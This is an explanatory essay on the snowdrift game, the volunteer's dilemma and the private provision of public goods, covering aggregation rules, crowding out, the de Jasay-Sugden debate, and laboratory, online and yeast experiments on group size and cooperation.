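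In all these examples, the required number of contributors stays the same as the group grows. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) instead fixes the number who can safely withhold. In one example, a company's employees must follow tedious security instructions, and a hacker attacks only if more than a certain number ignore them. A company with twice the staff therefore needs about twice as many careful people. In the stable mixed equilibrium, the probability that each employee follows the instructions rises towards one as the company grows. But average payoffs fall, and the range of starting points that leads to this equilibrium shrinks towards zero.

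### When people don't know each other's costs

All these drivers have the same costs and know it. Suppose instead that each driver's cost of walking to the farm is between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely, and that drivers know only their own cost. They choose at the same time, so they can't hold out to see who moves first, as they could in the war of attrition. In equilibrium, each driver walks if their cost is below some cutoff t. A driver whose cost is exactly t must be indifferent between walking and staying, so t equals 300 times the probability that all the others stay.

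| Number of drivers | Cutoff | Chance that nobody walks | Average payoff of a driver with a cost of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 5.5% | 229 |
| 5 | 54 | 11.7% | 246 |
| 10 | 47 | 12.9% | 253 |
| 100 | 41 | 13.3% | 259 |

The larger groups again fail more often, yet the driver with a cost of 80 does better in them. Anyone who stays in the car averages 300 − t, and the cutoff t falls as the group grows because the work goes to people who find it easier. A driver with a cost of 40 always walks and gets 260 in a group of any size. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) prove more generally that as the group grows, success may become less likely, but nobody's average payoff falls. Everyone's payoff approaches that of a person with the lowest possible cost.

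As the group grows, the chance of failure approaches the lowest possible cost divided by b, here 40/300, or about 13%. If costs range from 0 to 120 instead, the average cost is still 60, but a group of a hundred drivers fails only 1.6% of the time. A large group is much more reliable when a few of its members may have costs close to zero.

### People who expect the worst

In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) tries to explain why large groups in experiments often do better than the standard theory predicts. In the model, some people are so averse to uncertainty that they judge each choice by its worst possible result. A driver like this always walks, because walking guarantees 240 and staying in the car could yield 0. The others know that such people exist and rely on them. If these pessimists make up a tenth of every group, any group of ten contains one, so help is certain.

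That last step doesn't always hold if groups form at random. When each person has a 10% chance of being a pessimist, ten drivers have a 35% chance of including none. In smaller groups, the pessimists don't make help any more likely, because the other drivers walk less often, by just enough to keep the chance that nobody else goes at 20%. With these costs, the others stop walking altogether once there are 17 drivers. From then on, extra people make the group more reliable, and with 50 drivers the chance that nobody goes is about 0.5%.

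The result depends heavily on how common such pessimists are, and the studies Guha cites give figures from about 5% to 60%, depending on the group. Some of those studies asked people to divide money among others. In that setting, "maximin" usually means caring most about whoever gets least, which someone can do without expecting everyone else to stay in the car.

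## Which real public goods have this structure?

In the snowdrift game, one person can clear the road alone, so a second shovel doesn't change the result. With a park fund, each gift buys a little more park. A suburban street is quiet on a Sunday only if none of the neighbours mows the lawn. Which game people are in therefore depends on how their contributions combine, as well as on costs and benefits.

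Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for how contributions determine the amount of a public good. Under the sum rule, which economists had traditionally assumed, the amount is the total of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with city walls. The sum rule applies if a wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, the weakest-link rule if attackers get in wherever the wall is lowest, and the best-shot rule if the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

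### What the first contribution adds

Suppose two people can each contribute or withhold. Each contributor gives up 200, and the good is worth 300 to each person if both contribute. The rules differ in how much of that 300 comes from the first contribution.

| Rule | First adds | Second adds | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 300 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Volunteer's dilemma |
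| Sum, diminishing returns | 250 | 50 | 250 | 100 | 50 | 0 | Chicken |
| Sum, constant returns | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 | −50 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Sum, increasing returns | 50 | 250 | 50 | 100 | −150 | 0 | Assurance game |
| Weakest link | 0 | 300 | 0 | 100 | −200 | 0 | Assurance game |

A person gains by contributing alone if the first contribution adds more than 200 for them, and by joining another contributor if the second adds more than 200 for them. In chicken, only the first contribution is worth making. In the assurance game, only the second is, and in the prisoner's dilemma neither is. The sum rule can produce all three games, so knowing that contributions add up isn't enough to identify the game.

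Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, borrows the example of a quiet Sunday without lawn mowing from the political scientist Russell Hardin and treats it as an assurance game. Nobody can free ride, because a neighbour who mows no longer has any quiet to enjoy. But if one neighbour wrongly suspects that another wants to mow, everyone may end up mowing.

Theory therefore predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, in experiments where people contributed one after another. Free riding isn't necessarily harmful under the best-shot rule, because a second contribution would be wasted.

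When members have different costs, the effect of a larger group also depends on the rule. In Varian's model, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines the outcome under the sum rule, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose ratio is very high. Under the weakest-link rule, the outcome depends on the lowest ratio in the group, which is likely to be lower when there are more members.

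### Dykes, lakes and lighthouses

Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward argued in 1982 that many public goods are lumpy, and that people who need such a good are often playing chicken. A lumpy good, such as a bridge, is useless or nearly useless below a minimum amount. One of Taylor's examples is a dyke that protects two farms from flooding and that either farmer can maintain alone. If a sound dyke is worth 300 to each farmer and the work costs 200, they are in the same position as the two drivers.

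The game changes if neither farmer can do the job alone. Suppose each has time for only half the work, at a cost of 100, and a half-repaired dyke doesn't hold. Each then gets 200 if both work, and a farmer who works alone loses 100. A farmer who doesn't work gets 0, whatever the other does. This is an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which both farmers work and another in which neither does.

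Taylor and Ward thought that natural systems are often lumpy too. In a passage that Hovi quotes, they write that lakes, rivers and fisheries mostly keep their value up to a critical level of exploitation, beyond which it "falls catastrophically". Taylor's example is a lake that two factories use for their waste. Suppose a living lake is worth 300 to each factory, and treating its own waste costs a factory 200. If the lake can absorb one factory's waste but not both, it survives if either factory treats its waste, and the payoffs are those in the table's best-shot row. If it can't absorb even one factory's waste, both have to treat theirs, as in the weakest-link row. If the lake has no collapse point, and each factory's untreated waste does 150 of damage to each of them, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

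The factories can also face a prisoner's dilemma when the lake has a collapse point but nobody knows where it is. Suppose the lake is equally likely to absorb one load of waste or none. If neither factory treats its waste, the lake dies. If one does, it survives half the time, and if both do, it always survives. Each factory's treatment then adds an average of 150 to the lake's value for each of them, but costs the factory 200. Taylor and Ward's argument is therefore strongest for goods like the dyke, where people can see roughly how much work is enough. A fishery may be just as lumpy, but fishers rarely know how close it is to collapse.

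A lumpy good also doesn't create a game of chicken if it costs more than it is worth to any single contributor. Hovi describes fishermen who could build a lighthouse and split the cost equally among those who contribute. Suppose it costs 1,000 and is worth 300 to each of ten fishermen. A lone contributor would lose 700, and if anyone else contributes, the lighthouse gets built anyway. Not contributing is therefore the dominant strategy, although the lighthouse is worth three times its cost to the group. If it cost 200, the fishermen would be in a game of chicken.

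### Goods that come in any amount

Clearing snow is less of an all-or-nothing task than the story of the two drivers suggests. Hovi gives the example of neighbours who share a road that needs clearing each winter and can clear it more or less well. If nobody else will provide a good like this, a person does best to provide some of it only if the first bit is worth more to that person than it costs, which is plausible for the first pass of a snowplough. Hovi argues that this condition always holds, because otherwise the good wouldn't be worth its cost. The irrigation project is a counterexample, since Kim and the other farmers would all have gained from the full project, but none of them would have gained by contributing alone.

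*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analysed the standard model of a good that people can fund by any amount. For example, suppose two neighbours each have $120 a month to divide between their own spending and a snowplough fund. Each wants to maximise x × G, where x is what that neighbour has left to spend and G is the total in the fund.

Moving a dollar into the fund lowers x by one and raises G by one. This increases the product as long as x is larger than G, so each neighbour gives until the two are equal. If the neighbours' gifts are g₁ and g₂, the first one's best response is

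120 − g₁ = g₁ + g₂, or g₁ = 60 − g₂/2.

A neighbour who expects no help gives $60. One who expects the other to give $40 gives only $40, because the road will already be in better shape and the last $20 is more useful at home. Each neighbour gives 50 cents less for every extra dollar they expect from the other.

If both give $40, the fund is $80, each has $80 left to spend, and neither gains by changing. Both would be better off if each gave $60, since 60 × 120 is more than 80 × 80. But neither will give more alone, because each pays the whole of any extra dollar they give and ignores its benefit to the other. As in the snowdrift game, the neighbours contribute something, but too little. They don't face that game's coordination problem, because there is only one equilibrium and they move toward it if they take turns adjusting. If the first starts at $60, the second gives $30, the first cuts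 back to $45, and they soon settle close to $40.

Now suppose money also comes from somewhere else:

| Source of extra money | Each neighbour gives | Total fund | Left for each to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $80 | $80 |
| Tax of $15 on each neighbour | $25 | $80 | $80 |
| Outside grant of $30 | $30 | $90 | $90 |
| Tax of $60 on each neighbour | $0 | $120 | $60 |

The $15 tax changes nothing, because each neighbour gives $15 less. Economists say that the public money crowds out the private gifts, and Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, count this among the findings that surprised their field. A government can raise the total only by driving private giving to zero (*Public Goods Voluntary Provision*, lecture slides, 2017), as the $60 tax does.

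A grant from outside the group does better, but each $30 still raises the fund by only $10. The neighbours respond as they would to a gift from a third neighbour, cutting their own contributions by a total of $20. This crowding out isn't a waste, because the neighbours are better off, but it would disappoint a donor who wanted $30 more spent on clearing snow.

Moving money between the neighbours has no effect either, within limits. If their incomes are $140 and $100, they give $60 and $20, so the fund is still $80 and each has $80 left. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that this holds only if the money moves between contributors and none of them stops giving. If the incomes are $200 and $40, the poorer neighbour gives nothing and the richer one gives $100, so the fund grows to $100. Equalizing incomes can therefore reduce the supply of a public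 good.

### When one person pays for everything

Both neighbours give because each extra dollar given hurts more when they have less left to spend. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) has an example in which a dollar of private spending is always worth the same, and the person who wants the good most pays for all of it. If one neighbour's payoff is 100 ln G minus what they give, and the other's is 60 ln G minus what they give, the first wants a total fund of 100 and the second wants 60. When the second gives 60, the first adds 40, so the second has reason to give less. In the only equilibrium, the first gives 100 and the second gives nothing. The fund is again too small, since the best total for the pair is 160.

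The keener neighbour can avoid paying by moving first and visibly committing to give nothing, with no way to go back on it. The other neighbour then gives 60, and the keener one's payoff is about 409, compared with 361 for paying the full 100. Like the driver who throws away the shovel, the keener neighbour gains by committing not to contribute, but here the good also shrinks from 100 to 60. Varian shows that the keener person would rather pay for everything only if the other values the good less than about 37% as much.

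In the later paper on system reliability, Varian treats best-shot goods as equivalent to this case, with the keenest person as the only contributor. But when two people's valuations are this close, there is another equilibrium, in which the less keen person is the only contributor. Suppose each neighbour can build only a separate wall, and only the higher wall counts. If the less keen neighbour builds a wall of 60, the keener one can't add 40 to it and would have to build a new wall of 100. That would give the keener neighbour a payoff of 361 instead of 409, so the keener neighbour builds nothing. Best-shot goods therefore have the same problem as chicken, in that either person could be the only contributor, even when people can choose how much to give.

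### Many small gifts

The model fits large groups poorly. It predicts that 100 neighbours who each have $120 and the same preferences as the original two will give about $1.19 each, for a fund of $119, although they would all be better off if each gave $60, for a fund of $6,000. If one of them gives an extra dollar, the other 99 cut their gifts by a total of 99 cents. In *Reciprocity*, Sugden (1984) finds the theory hard to reconcile with organizations such as Britain's lifeboat service, which depends on voluntary contributions.

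The prediction is even stranger when incomes differ. In the example, people give only if their income is larger than the whole fund, so in a large group only the very richest give. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, proved more generally that the share of people who give falls towards zero as the economy grows, and concluded that the model has little, if any, predictive power for charity. Bernheim (1986) had already called the model's implications "untenable" and traced them to the assumption that people care about their own gift only for what it adds to the total.

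One repair is to assume that people also enjoy giving, which economists call a "warm glow". Paying a tax doesn't bring the same pleasure, so it isn't a perfect substitute for giving, and taxes only partly crowd out gifts. Sugden instead proposes a moral rule that people shouldn't free ride when everyone else in their group contributes. Each person should match the others' gifts, as long as those gifts are no larger than that person would want everybody to give. Among the 100 neighbours, any equal gift between $1.19 and $60 is then an equilibrium. This is no longer anything like a snowdrift game, because a generous neighbour makes the others want to give more instead of less.

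People can also make a divisible good lumpy on purpose. Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, give the example of a committee that needs a quorum to decide anything, a rule that may persuade members to turn up. Suppose the plough company comes only if the two original neighbours raise $120, and keeps whatever they give even if they fall short. Each giving $60 is now an equilibrium, because if either gives less, the plough doesn't come. But both giving nothing is also an equilibrium, so the target could increase the total from a dependable $80 to $120 or reduce it to nothing.

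### A painting and a hundred pledges

In his 1989 book *Social Contract, Free Ride*, the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay based an argument against the state on the lumpiness of public goods. He argued that public goods are lumpy by nature, and that people deciding whether to pay for them have the payoffs of chicken, a game he called "straddle". Some of them will then pay out of self-interest rather than risk going without. He was answering the claim, often used by governments to justify taxes, that nobody would pay for public goods voluntarily.

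Sugden disputed both steps in a review, *Suckers, Free Riders, and Public Goods*. His counterexample to the first is a city's parks, whose area can grow by any amount, with each addition making them slightly less crowded and more pleasant. De Jasay answered in *Indivisibility, Probability and Game Theory* that a good isn't truly public until there is enough of it for everybody who wants to use it. By this standard, a television transmitter has to reach every home, and a health service has to keep its waiting lists short enough that people don't go private.

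Sugden is right about parks, but whether a good is divisible matters less than he and de Jasay suggest. The two neighbours with the snowplough fund had a perfectly divisible good and still gave $80. Sugden's conclusion that nobody would typically give anything holds only if the first bit of park is worth less to any one resident than it costs, which is true in most cities. De Jasay's bridge is indivisible, but if it costs more than any one person would pay, it differs from two-player chicken, where one contributor is enough.

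The second step in de Jasay's argument is the move from two people to many. To test it, Sugden grants that the good is lumpy and imagines a gallery that needs 100 units of money to buy a famous painting. There are 100 art lovers, and the painting is worth v to each of them. Each can pledge to pay up to 2 units. If at least 50 people pledge, they split the cost equally. Otherwise, nobody pays.

A pledge changes the outcome only if exactly 49 of the other 99 people pledge. It then costs 2 and brings v, so withholding isn't dominant if v is above 2. Up to this point, Sugden agrees with de Jasay. But suppose each of the others pledges with probability one half. The chance that exactly 49 do is about 8%, while the chance that 50 or more do, so that a free ride works, is 50%. A pledger pays nothing if the appeal fails and less than 2 if more than 50 people pledge, so the expected cost of a pledge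 is about 1.08. For 8% of v to cover that, v has to be about 13.6 (Sugden gives 13.5). The same calculation for other probabilities shows how much the painting has to be worth:

| Chance that each person pledges | Value to each person that makes pledging break even | Chance that the gallery buys the painting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4 | 0.002% |
| 40% | 5.2 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 13.6 | 54% |
| 60% | 190 | 98% |

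Each row is a mixed equilibrium. The cost is 1 per art lover, so the middle column is also the ratio of total benefit to total cost. When the group values a painting at about five times its price, the painting almost always leaves the country.

De Jasay accused Sugden of a gross error, that of multiplying the benefit by the probability of obtaining it, 0.16, while treating the cost of 2 as certain. The accusation is mistaken. The 0.16 in Sugden's review is the ratio of the 8% to the 50%, not a probability, and the cost of 1.08 already reflects the chance that the gallery never collects. If Sugden had treated the cost of 2 as certain, v would have had to be 25.

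De Jasay's other, better reply is that nothing forces people to believe that everyone else is tossing a coin. Someone who expects fewer than 50 pledges has no prospect of a free ride and loses nothing by pledging. If all 100 art lovers are this pessimistic, all of them pledge, the gallery gets its painting, and each pays 1. He adds that people respond to what they expect, without working out what others will do in response to them, so he sees no need for a Nash equilibrium.

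This could well happen once. But the 100 pledges show that everybody's expectations were wrong, so an art lover who remembers them has good reason not to pledge at the gallery's next appeal. De Jasay's argument therefore works for one-off appeals to pessimistic people, and Sugden's for appeals where people have a realistic idea of what others will do. The pledges have the structure of chicken, as de Jasay says, because a pledge is worth making when few others pledge and not when many do. That structure keeps the number of pledges above zero, but it doesn't guarantee the 50 needed for the painting.

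Sugden's figures also depend on everyone pledging at random and in secret. If exactly 50 particular people pledge, none of them can gain by withdrawing as long as v is above 2. This could happen if the art lovers decided one at a time, in a known order, with a running total that everyone could see. The first 50 would decline, knowing that the last 50 would then all be needed and would all pledge, so even a painting worth only slightly more than 2 to each person would be safe. But real donors have no fixed order and can wait to see whether others give first, as in the war of attrition.

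De Jasay concedes at the end that he can't disprove that, without a state, people might fail to provide public goods unless the benefit were much greater than the cost. He adds that if the benefit were not much greater, compulsory provision would also be hard to justify, except to someone who thinks coercion is harmless and costs nothing. This concedes a lot in Sugden's example. If the painting is worth 5 to each art lover, a compulsory payment of 1 would leave each of them 4 better off, while voluntary pledges would fail more than 97% of the time. To reject the tax, de Jasay has to hold that being forced to pay 1 is a harm worth more than 4. Some people do believe that, but it is a claim about the value of liberty rather than about chicken.

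## Do people and other organisms behave as the theory predicts?

In 2006, 96 students at the University of Lausanne played for the two drivers' payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 in an experiment reported in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007). Half of the 48 pairs played the snowdrift game and half played the prisoner's dilemma. Each pair played 12 rounds, and the experimenters told them that the game might end after any round. The players couldn't see each other, didn't know who their partner was, and chose by holding up a card.

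| | Partner contributes | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Snowdrift: contribute** | 200 | 100 |
| **Snowdrift: withhold** | 300 | 0 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: contribute** | 300 | −100 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: withhold** | 400 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma here has b = 400 and c = 100, so the four payoffs average 150 in both games. If the partner contributes, withholding earns a player 100 more than contributing in either game. If the partner withholds, withholding earns 100 more in the prisoner's dilemma but 100 less in the snowdrift game. Mutual contribution earns each player 300 in the prisoner's dilemma and 200 in the snowdrift game, a difference that should encourage contributing in the prisoner's dilemma if it has any effect.

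The students nevertheless contributed much more often in the snowdrift game (48% of the time) than in the prisoner's dilemma (29%). For a single round, theory predicts 50% and 0%. The snowdrift rate did not differ significantly from the prediction, but the prisoner's dilemma rate was far higher than predicted. In both games, contributions were highest in the first round and then stayed fairly steady.

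### What a rate of one half can mean

Pairs could reach 50% if one player dug every time, if the two took turns, or if each decided more or less at random. The payoffs help distinguish these patterns. The two players average 200 each in a round when somebody digs and 0 when nobody does, so turn-takers would average 200. The students averaged about 145, so somebody dug in about 73% of rounds. Two people who each dig 48% of the time, independently of each other, would also clear the road in 73% of rounds.

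So the students as a group did about as well as the mixed equilibrium predicts, though the average may combine pairs that took turns with pairs that got stuck. This is better evidence for the theory than the 48% alone, because tossing coins would also produce 50%. Kümmerli and colleagues used only one payoff table for each game. With the same benefit, the predicted cooperation rate would have been 80% at a cost of 100 and 29% at a cost of 250. The evidence would have been much stronger if the students' cooperation rate had changed with the cost as predicted.

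Something else must explain the 29% in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition may do so. With these payoffs, a player who breaks an agreement to contribute gains 100 once and can lose 300 in every later round, so the agreement can hold if there is at least a one-in-four chance of another round. But the theory of repeated games also allows both players to withhold forever, so it doesn't predict the 29%, though it is consistent with it.

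Kümmerli and colleagues conclude that repetition raises contributions in the prisoner's dilemma but only maintains them in the snowdrift game. However, none of their students played just one round. The researchers compared repeated play with a theoretical figure for single rounds, and students who contributed out of kindness would have produced the same excess over that figure in the prisoner's dilemma. Kindness could also explain why the snowdrift game showed no such excess. A student who noticed that a partner always dug would do best to stop digging, and the pair would average 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has no new reason to withhold when the other is kind, because withholding already earned more.

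Men and women differed only in the prisoner's dilemma, where pairs of women contributed more than twice as often as pairs of men. Women earned an average of 1,441 over the 12 rounds, against 783 for men. One theory in social science had predicted a difference only in the snowdrift game. It holds that men tend to withhold out of greed and women out of fear that their partner will withhold. Both motives lead to withholding in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the snowdrift game a driver who fears that the other will stay in the car has a reason to dig.

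The experimenters also looked for players who followed win-stay, lose-shift or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The rules differ after a player has withheld while the partner contributed. A tit-for-tat player then contributes, while a win-stay, lose-shift player withholds again. By this test, 19 students played something like tit-for-tat and 32 something like win-stay, lose-shift. Both groups earned more than the remaining 45 students in both games. The classification is rough, because two such occasions were enough to put a student in either group.

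The prizes are a more serious limitation. In each game, only the four highest scorers among the 48 players won anything, between 10 and 40 Swiss francs. A student who fell behind had little reason to protect an average score and some reason to gamble. Kümmerli and colleagues accept that other prizes or payoffs might change how much people contribute, but expect contributions in both games to shift in the same way. That is plausible, though their experiment doesn't test it.

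### More bystanders, fewer volunteers

Psychologists were studying group size in emergencies before Diekmann described the volunteer's dilemma. In 1964 Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York, and newspapers claimed that almost 40 neighbours had watched without calling the police. Researchers later found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the story prompted John Darley and Bibb Latané to stage an emergency in 1968. One person in each group of two, three or six pretended to have a seizure, and the larger the group, the less likely the subject was to report it (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018, *Yes, I’ll do it*).

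Each group contained only one real subject, and the rest were the experimenters' assistants. The experiment could therefore show that a bystander is less likely to help in a larger group, but not that a victim is less likely to be helped. That depends on whether the extra bystanders make up for each one's greater reluctance. In the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma they don't, so the chance that nobody helps rises with the size of the group.

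Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, tested both parts of this prediction with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people. Everyone in a group got 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and each volunteer paid 0.2. Volunteering therefore cost a quarter of the 0.8 it gained when nobody else volunteered. Each subject made 20 decisions. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, whereas the equilibrium predicts that they should be more likely to.

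Goeree and colleagues explain this with a quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer of them when a mistake costs more. The probability p of volunteering then satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(A − B),

where A is the average payoff from volunteering and B the average payoff from withholding. The number λ measures how strongly people respond to the difference. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and as λ grows they approach the ordinary Nash equilibrium. A re-analysis of the same data, *Application*, puts λ at about 11 and gives a fitted volunteering rate for each group size. The last two columns below follow from the two sets of rates:

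| Group size | Volunteers, Nash equilibrium | Volunteers, fitted model | Nobody volunteers, Nash equilibrium | Nobody volunteers, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The fitted columns are the model's estimates rather than raw counts, but they show how mistakes can reverse the effect. Mistakes pull everyone's rate of volunteering toward 50%. This makes help less likely in a pair, where people should volunteer most of the time, but more likely in a group of 12, where they should mostly withhold and one mistaken volunteer is enough for everybody. At the fitted rates, a member of a group of 12 earns an average of 0.80 by volunteering and 0.93 by withholding, but a fifth of members still volunteer.

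Some of these people may not be making mistakes. Individuals differed more than the basic model allows, with some volunteering often and others rarely. Goeree and colleagues therefore tried versions of the model in which some people get a warm glow from volunteering or dislike being one of several volunteers. People who enjoy helping look much the same in the data as people who choose carelessly, and both make large groups more likely to produce a volunteer.

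### Groups of a hundred

Kopányi-Peuker studied the volunteer's dilemma in much larger groups. In laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people each played the game once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others.

| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Mixed equilibrium | Volunteered at €8 | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
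| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

The equilibrium predicts the rate of volunteering almost exactly for groups of three at the lower cost, but its prediction is far too low for groups of a hundred. About a fifth of the people in the large groups volunteered, almost regardless of group size or cost. All 16 groups with 15 or more members therefore had at least one volunteer, although the equilibrium chance of this is only about 50% at the lower cost and 20% at the higher one. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher.

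The extra volunteers wasted some money. In the largest group about 22 people paid €5 each for something that one of them could have provided. Even so, that group earned 90% of what it would have earned with a single volunteer, because the waste was small next to €10 for each of 103 people. The groups of three at the same cost earned only 61% of the best possible total. (There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the individual choices are better evidence than the group results.)

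People in these experiments decided simultaneously, so they couldn't wait to see whether someone else would volunteer. People do wait when they can. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited them all, and the round ended as soon as someone did. About 84% of groups found a volunteer before time ran out, but about two-thirds of those found one only in the last moments. This closely resembles the war of attrition, except that these groups had a deadline.

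### A job in a team of 300

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, studied the volunteer's dilemma in an online labour market. More than 2,000 German-speaking workers each rated 30 forum comments for sentiment and hate speech, for 90 cents. The experimenters, posing as employers, then asked for one volunteer per team to rate 30 more. If anyone in the team agreed, every member got another 90 cents. The workers knew whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members, but not whether anybody else had already volunteered.

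Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whatever the size of the team. A second experiment with 2,733 workers gave almost the same result. The workers had noticed the team size, since 93% remembered it afterwards, and they responded to money. When a worker's bonus depended only on their own decision, 68% took the extra job, compared with 27% when there was no bonus.

At these rates, more than 150 people in a team of 300 would do a job that needs only one. In the mixed equilibrium almost no one on the team would volunteer, and in the efficient pure equilibrium only one person would. The first batch of comments took workers about 15 minutes on average, so the volunteers would spend more than 35 hours in total, though a manager who only wants the job done might be pleased.

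In teams of 30 or 300, somebody else was practically certain to volunteer, but workers on average put the chance at about 70%. Given that belief, workers who cared only about money would have volunteered only if avoiding the work was worth less than 30% of the bonus to them. They should also have been less willing to volunteer the more confident they were that somebody else would. Instead, the probability of volunteering rose by half a percentage point for every extra percentage point of confidence.

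Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to look selfish, to themselves or to the employer, when they think their colleagues are helping. The link could also run the other way, because people who have already decided to volunteer may assume that others are like them. If the link does come from a wish to do one's part, it undermines the mechanism that makes the snowdrift game stable. People who contribute because others contribute are playing something closer to an assurance game, in which contributions can spread or collapse together.

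One possible reason that workers on a website behave so differently from students in a laboratory is that their ratings had a real use, in research on hate speech, as Hillenbrand and colleagues point out. In a further experiment with 338 people, they told some workers that the extra ratings would be used only to decide the bonus. Among these workers, volunteering fell from 72% in teams of 3 to 55% in teams of 30. Among those told that their ratings mattered, it fell from 73% to 64%, a drop that was not statistically significant. But the two drops, of 17 and 9 points, are too similar for so small an experiment to show that purpose made the difference. It is still unclear why team size has so little effect on this platform, although the pattern itself is well established.

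### Does the strong player pay?

In the mixed equilibrium of an unequal volunteer's dilemma, the person who can do the job most cheaply is the least likely to do it. Diekmann tested this paradox on 328 students at the University of Mannheim, whom he recruited in the cafeteria at lunchtime. Each made one decision in a volunteer's dilemma, and he analysed the answers of the 301 who had understood the payoffs. The benefit was 100 points, which he announced were worth 10 German marks, and the costs varied. In two-player games the results were as follows:

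| Own cost | Partner's cost | Should volunteer, mixed equilibrium | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 50 | 40 | 60% | 45% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 19% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 7% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% | 84% |

The mixed equilibrium predicts that a student whose cost is 80 will nearly always volunteer when their partner's cost is 20, but only 7% did. Students' behaviour was much closer to the pure equilibrium in which the player with the lower cost volunteers, especially when the difference in costs was large.

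A large difference in costs also made the players better at dividing up the work. Diekmann never matched the students with each other, but the percentages show what would have happened if he had. Exactly one person would have volunteered in 48% of pairs with equal costs of 50, 52% of pairs with costs of 40 and 50, and 78% of pairs with costs of 10 and 50. The chance of at least one volunteer would have risen from 85% with equal costs to 96% with costs of 10 and 50. Inequality helps people coordinate when it is big enough for both of them to think it settles who should volunteer.

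The results for groups of five were less clear. A student with a cost of 40 and four partners with costs of 50 volunteered 30% of the time, while students with a cost of 50 who had one partner with a cost of 40 volunteered 56% of the time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger players, those with lower costs, were more likely to volunteer. Diekmann suspected that the 56% was a fluke, since none of his earlier experiments had found so much volunteering, and the cost difference was small.

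A later experiment supports him. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, studied groups in which one person is enough to punish someone who breaks a norm. When punishing cost every member the same, each was less likely to punish in a larger group. When it cost one member less, groups tacitly coordinated on that person as the punisher.

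*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* also studied punishment, in groups of four in which one member could steal half of what each of the others had. If any one victim paid a fee, all the victims got their money back. Groups changed after each of 30 rounds. For the first 15 rounds, a thief who was caught only had to return the money, and after that the thief also paid a penalty. The victims faced a volunteer's dilemma within a larger dilemma about stealing, and in the experiment tacit coordination among them helped deter stealing.

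The order of moves can determine who contributes even if the players are equal. Whoever decides first can withhold, like the driver who throws away the shovel, leaving the other to contribute or give up the benefit too. Harrison and Hirshleifer found heavy free riding in best-shot games where people contributed one after another, which fits the prediction that the second mover will contribute.

These experiments mostly start from the assumption that people care about their own money and then look for departures from it. *Let George Do It* instead set out to classify people by their reasons for helping. Its subjects were in groups of two to eight in which all but one member had received $10, and the researchers watched who would help the one left out. Motives matter for group size because someone who simply wants the person to get help is glad if another member provides it, and so is in a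 volunteer's dilemma, while someone who wants to be the helper is not.

### Yeast that share sugar

Yeast cells have no expectations or sense of fairness, which removes some of the difficulties with human subjects. Many strains make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose (ordinary sugar) outside the cell into glucose and fructose, which are easier to use. Neighbouring cells can take up these sugars too, even if they belong to strains that don't make the enzyme.

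Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game depends on how much of the sugar a producing cell keeps. If all of it spread evenly among the cells, a producer would spend energy making the enzyme but get no more sugar than any other cell. Non-producers would then grow faster in every mixture, and producers would die out. Some biologists had earlier interpreted the system as this kind of prisoner's dilemma. In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden measured the share of sugar that a producer keeps and found that producers and non-producers coexist, as in a snowdrift game.

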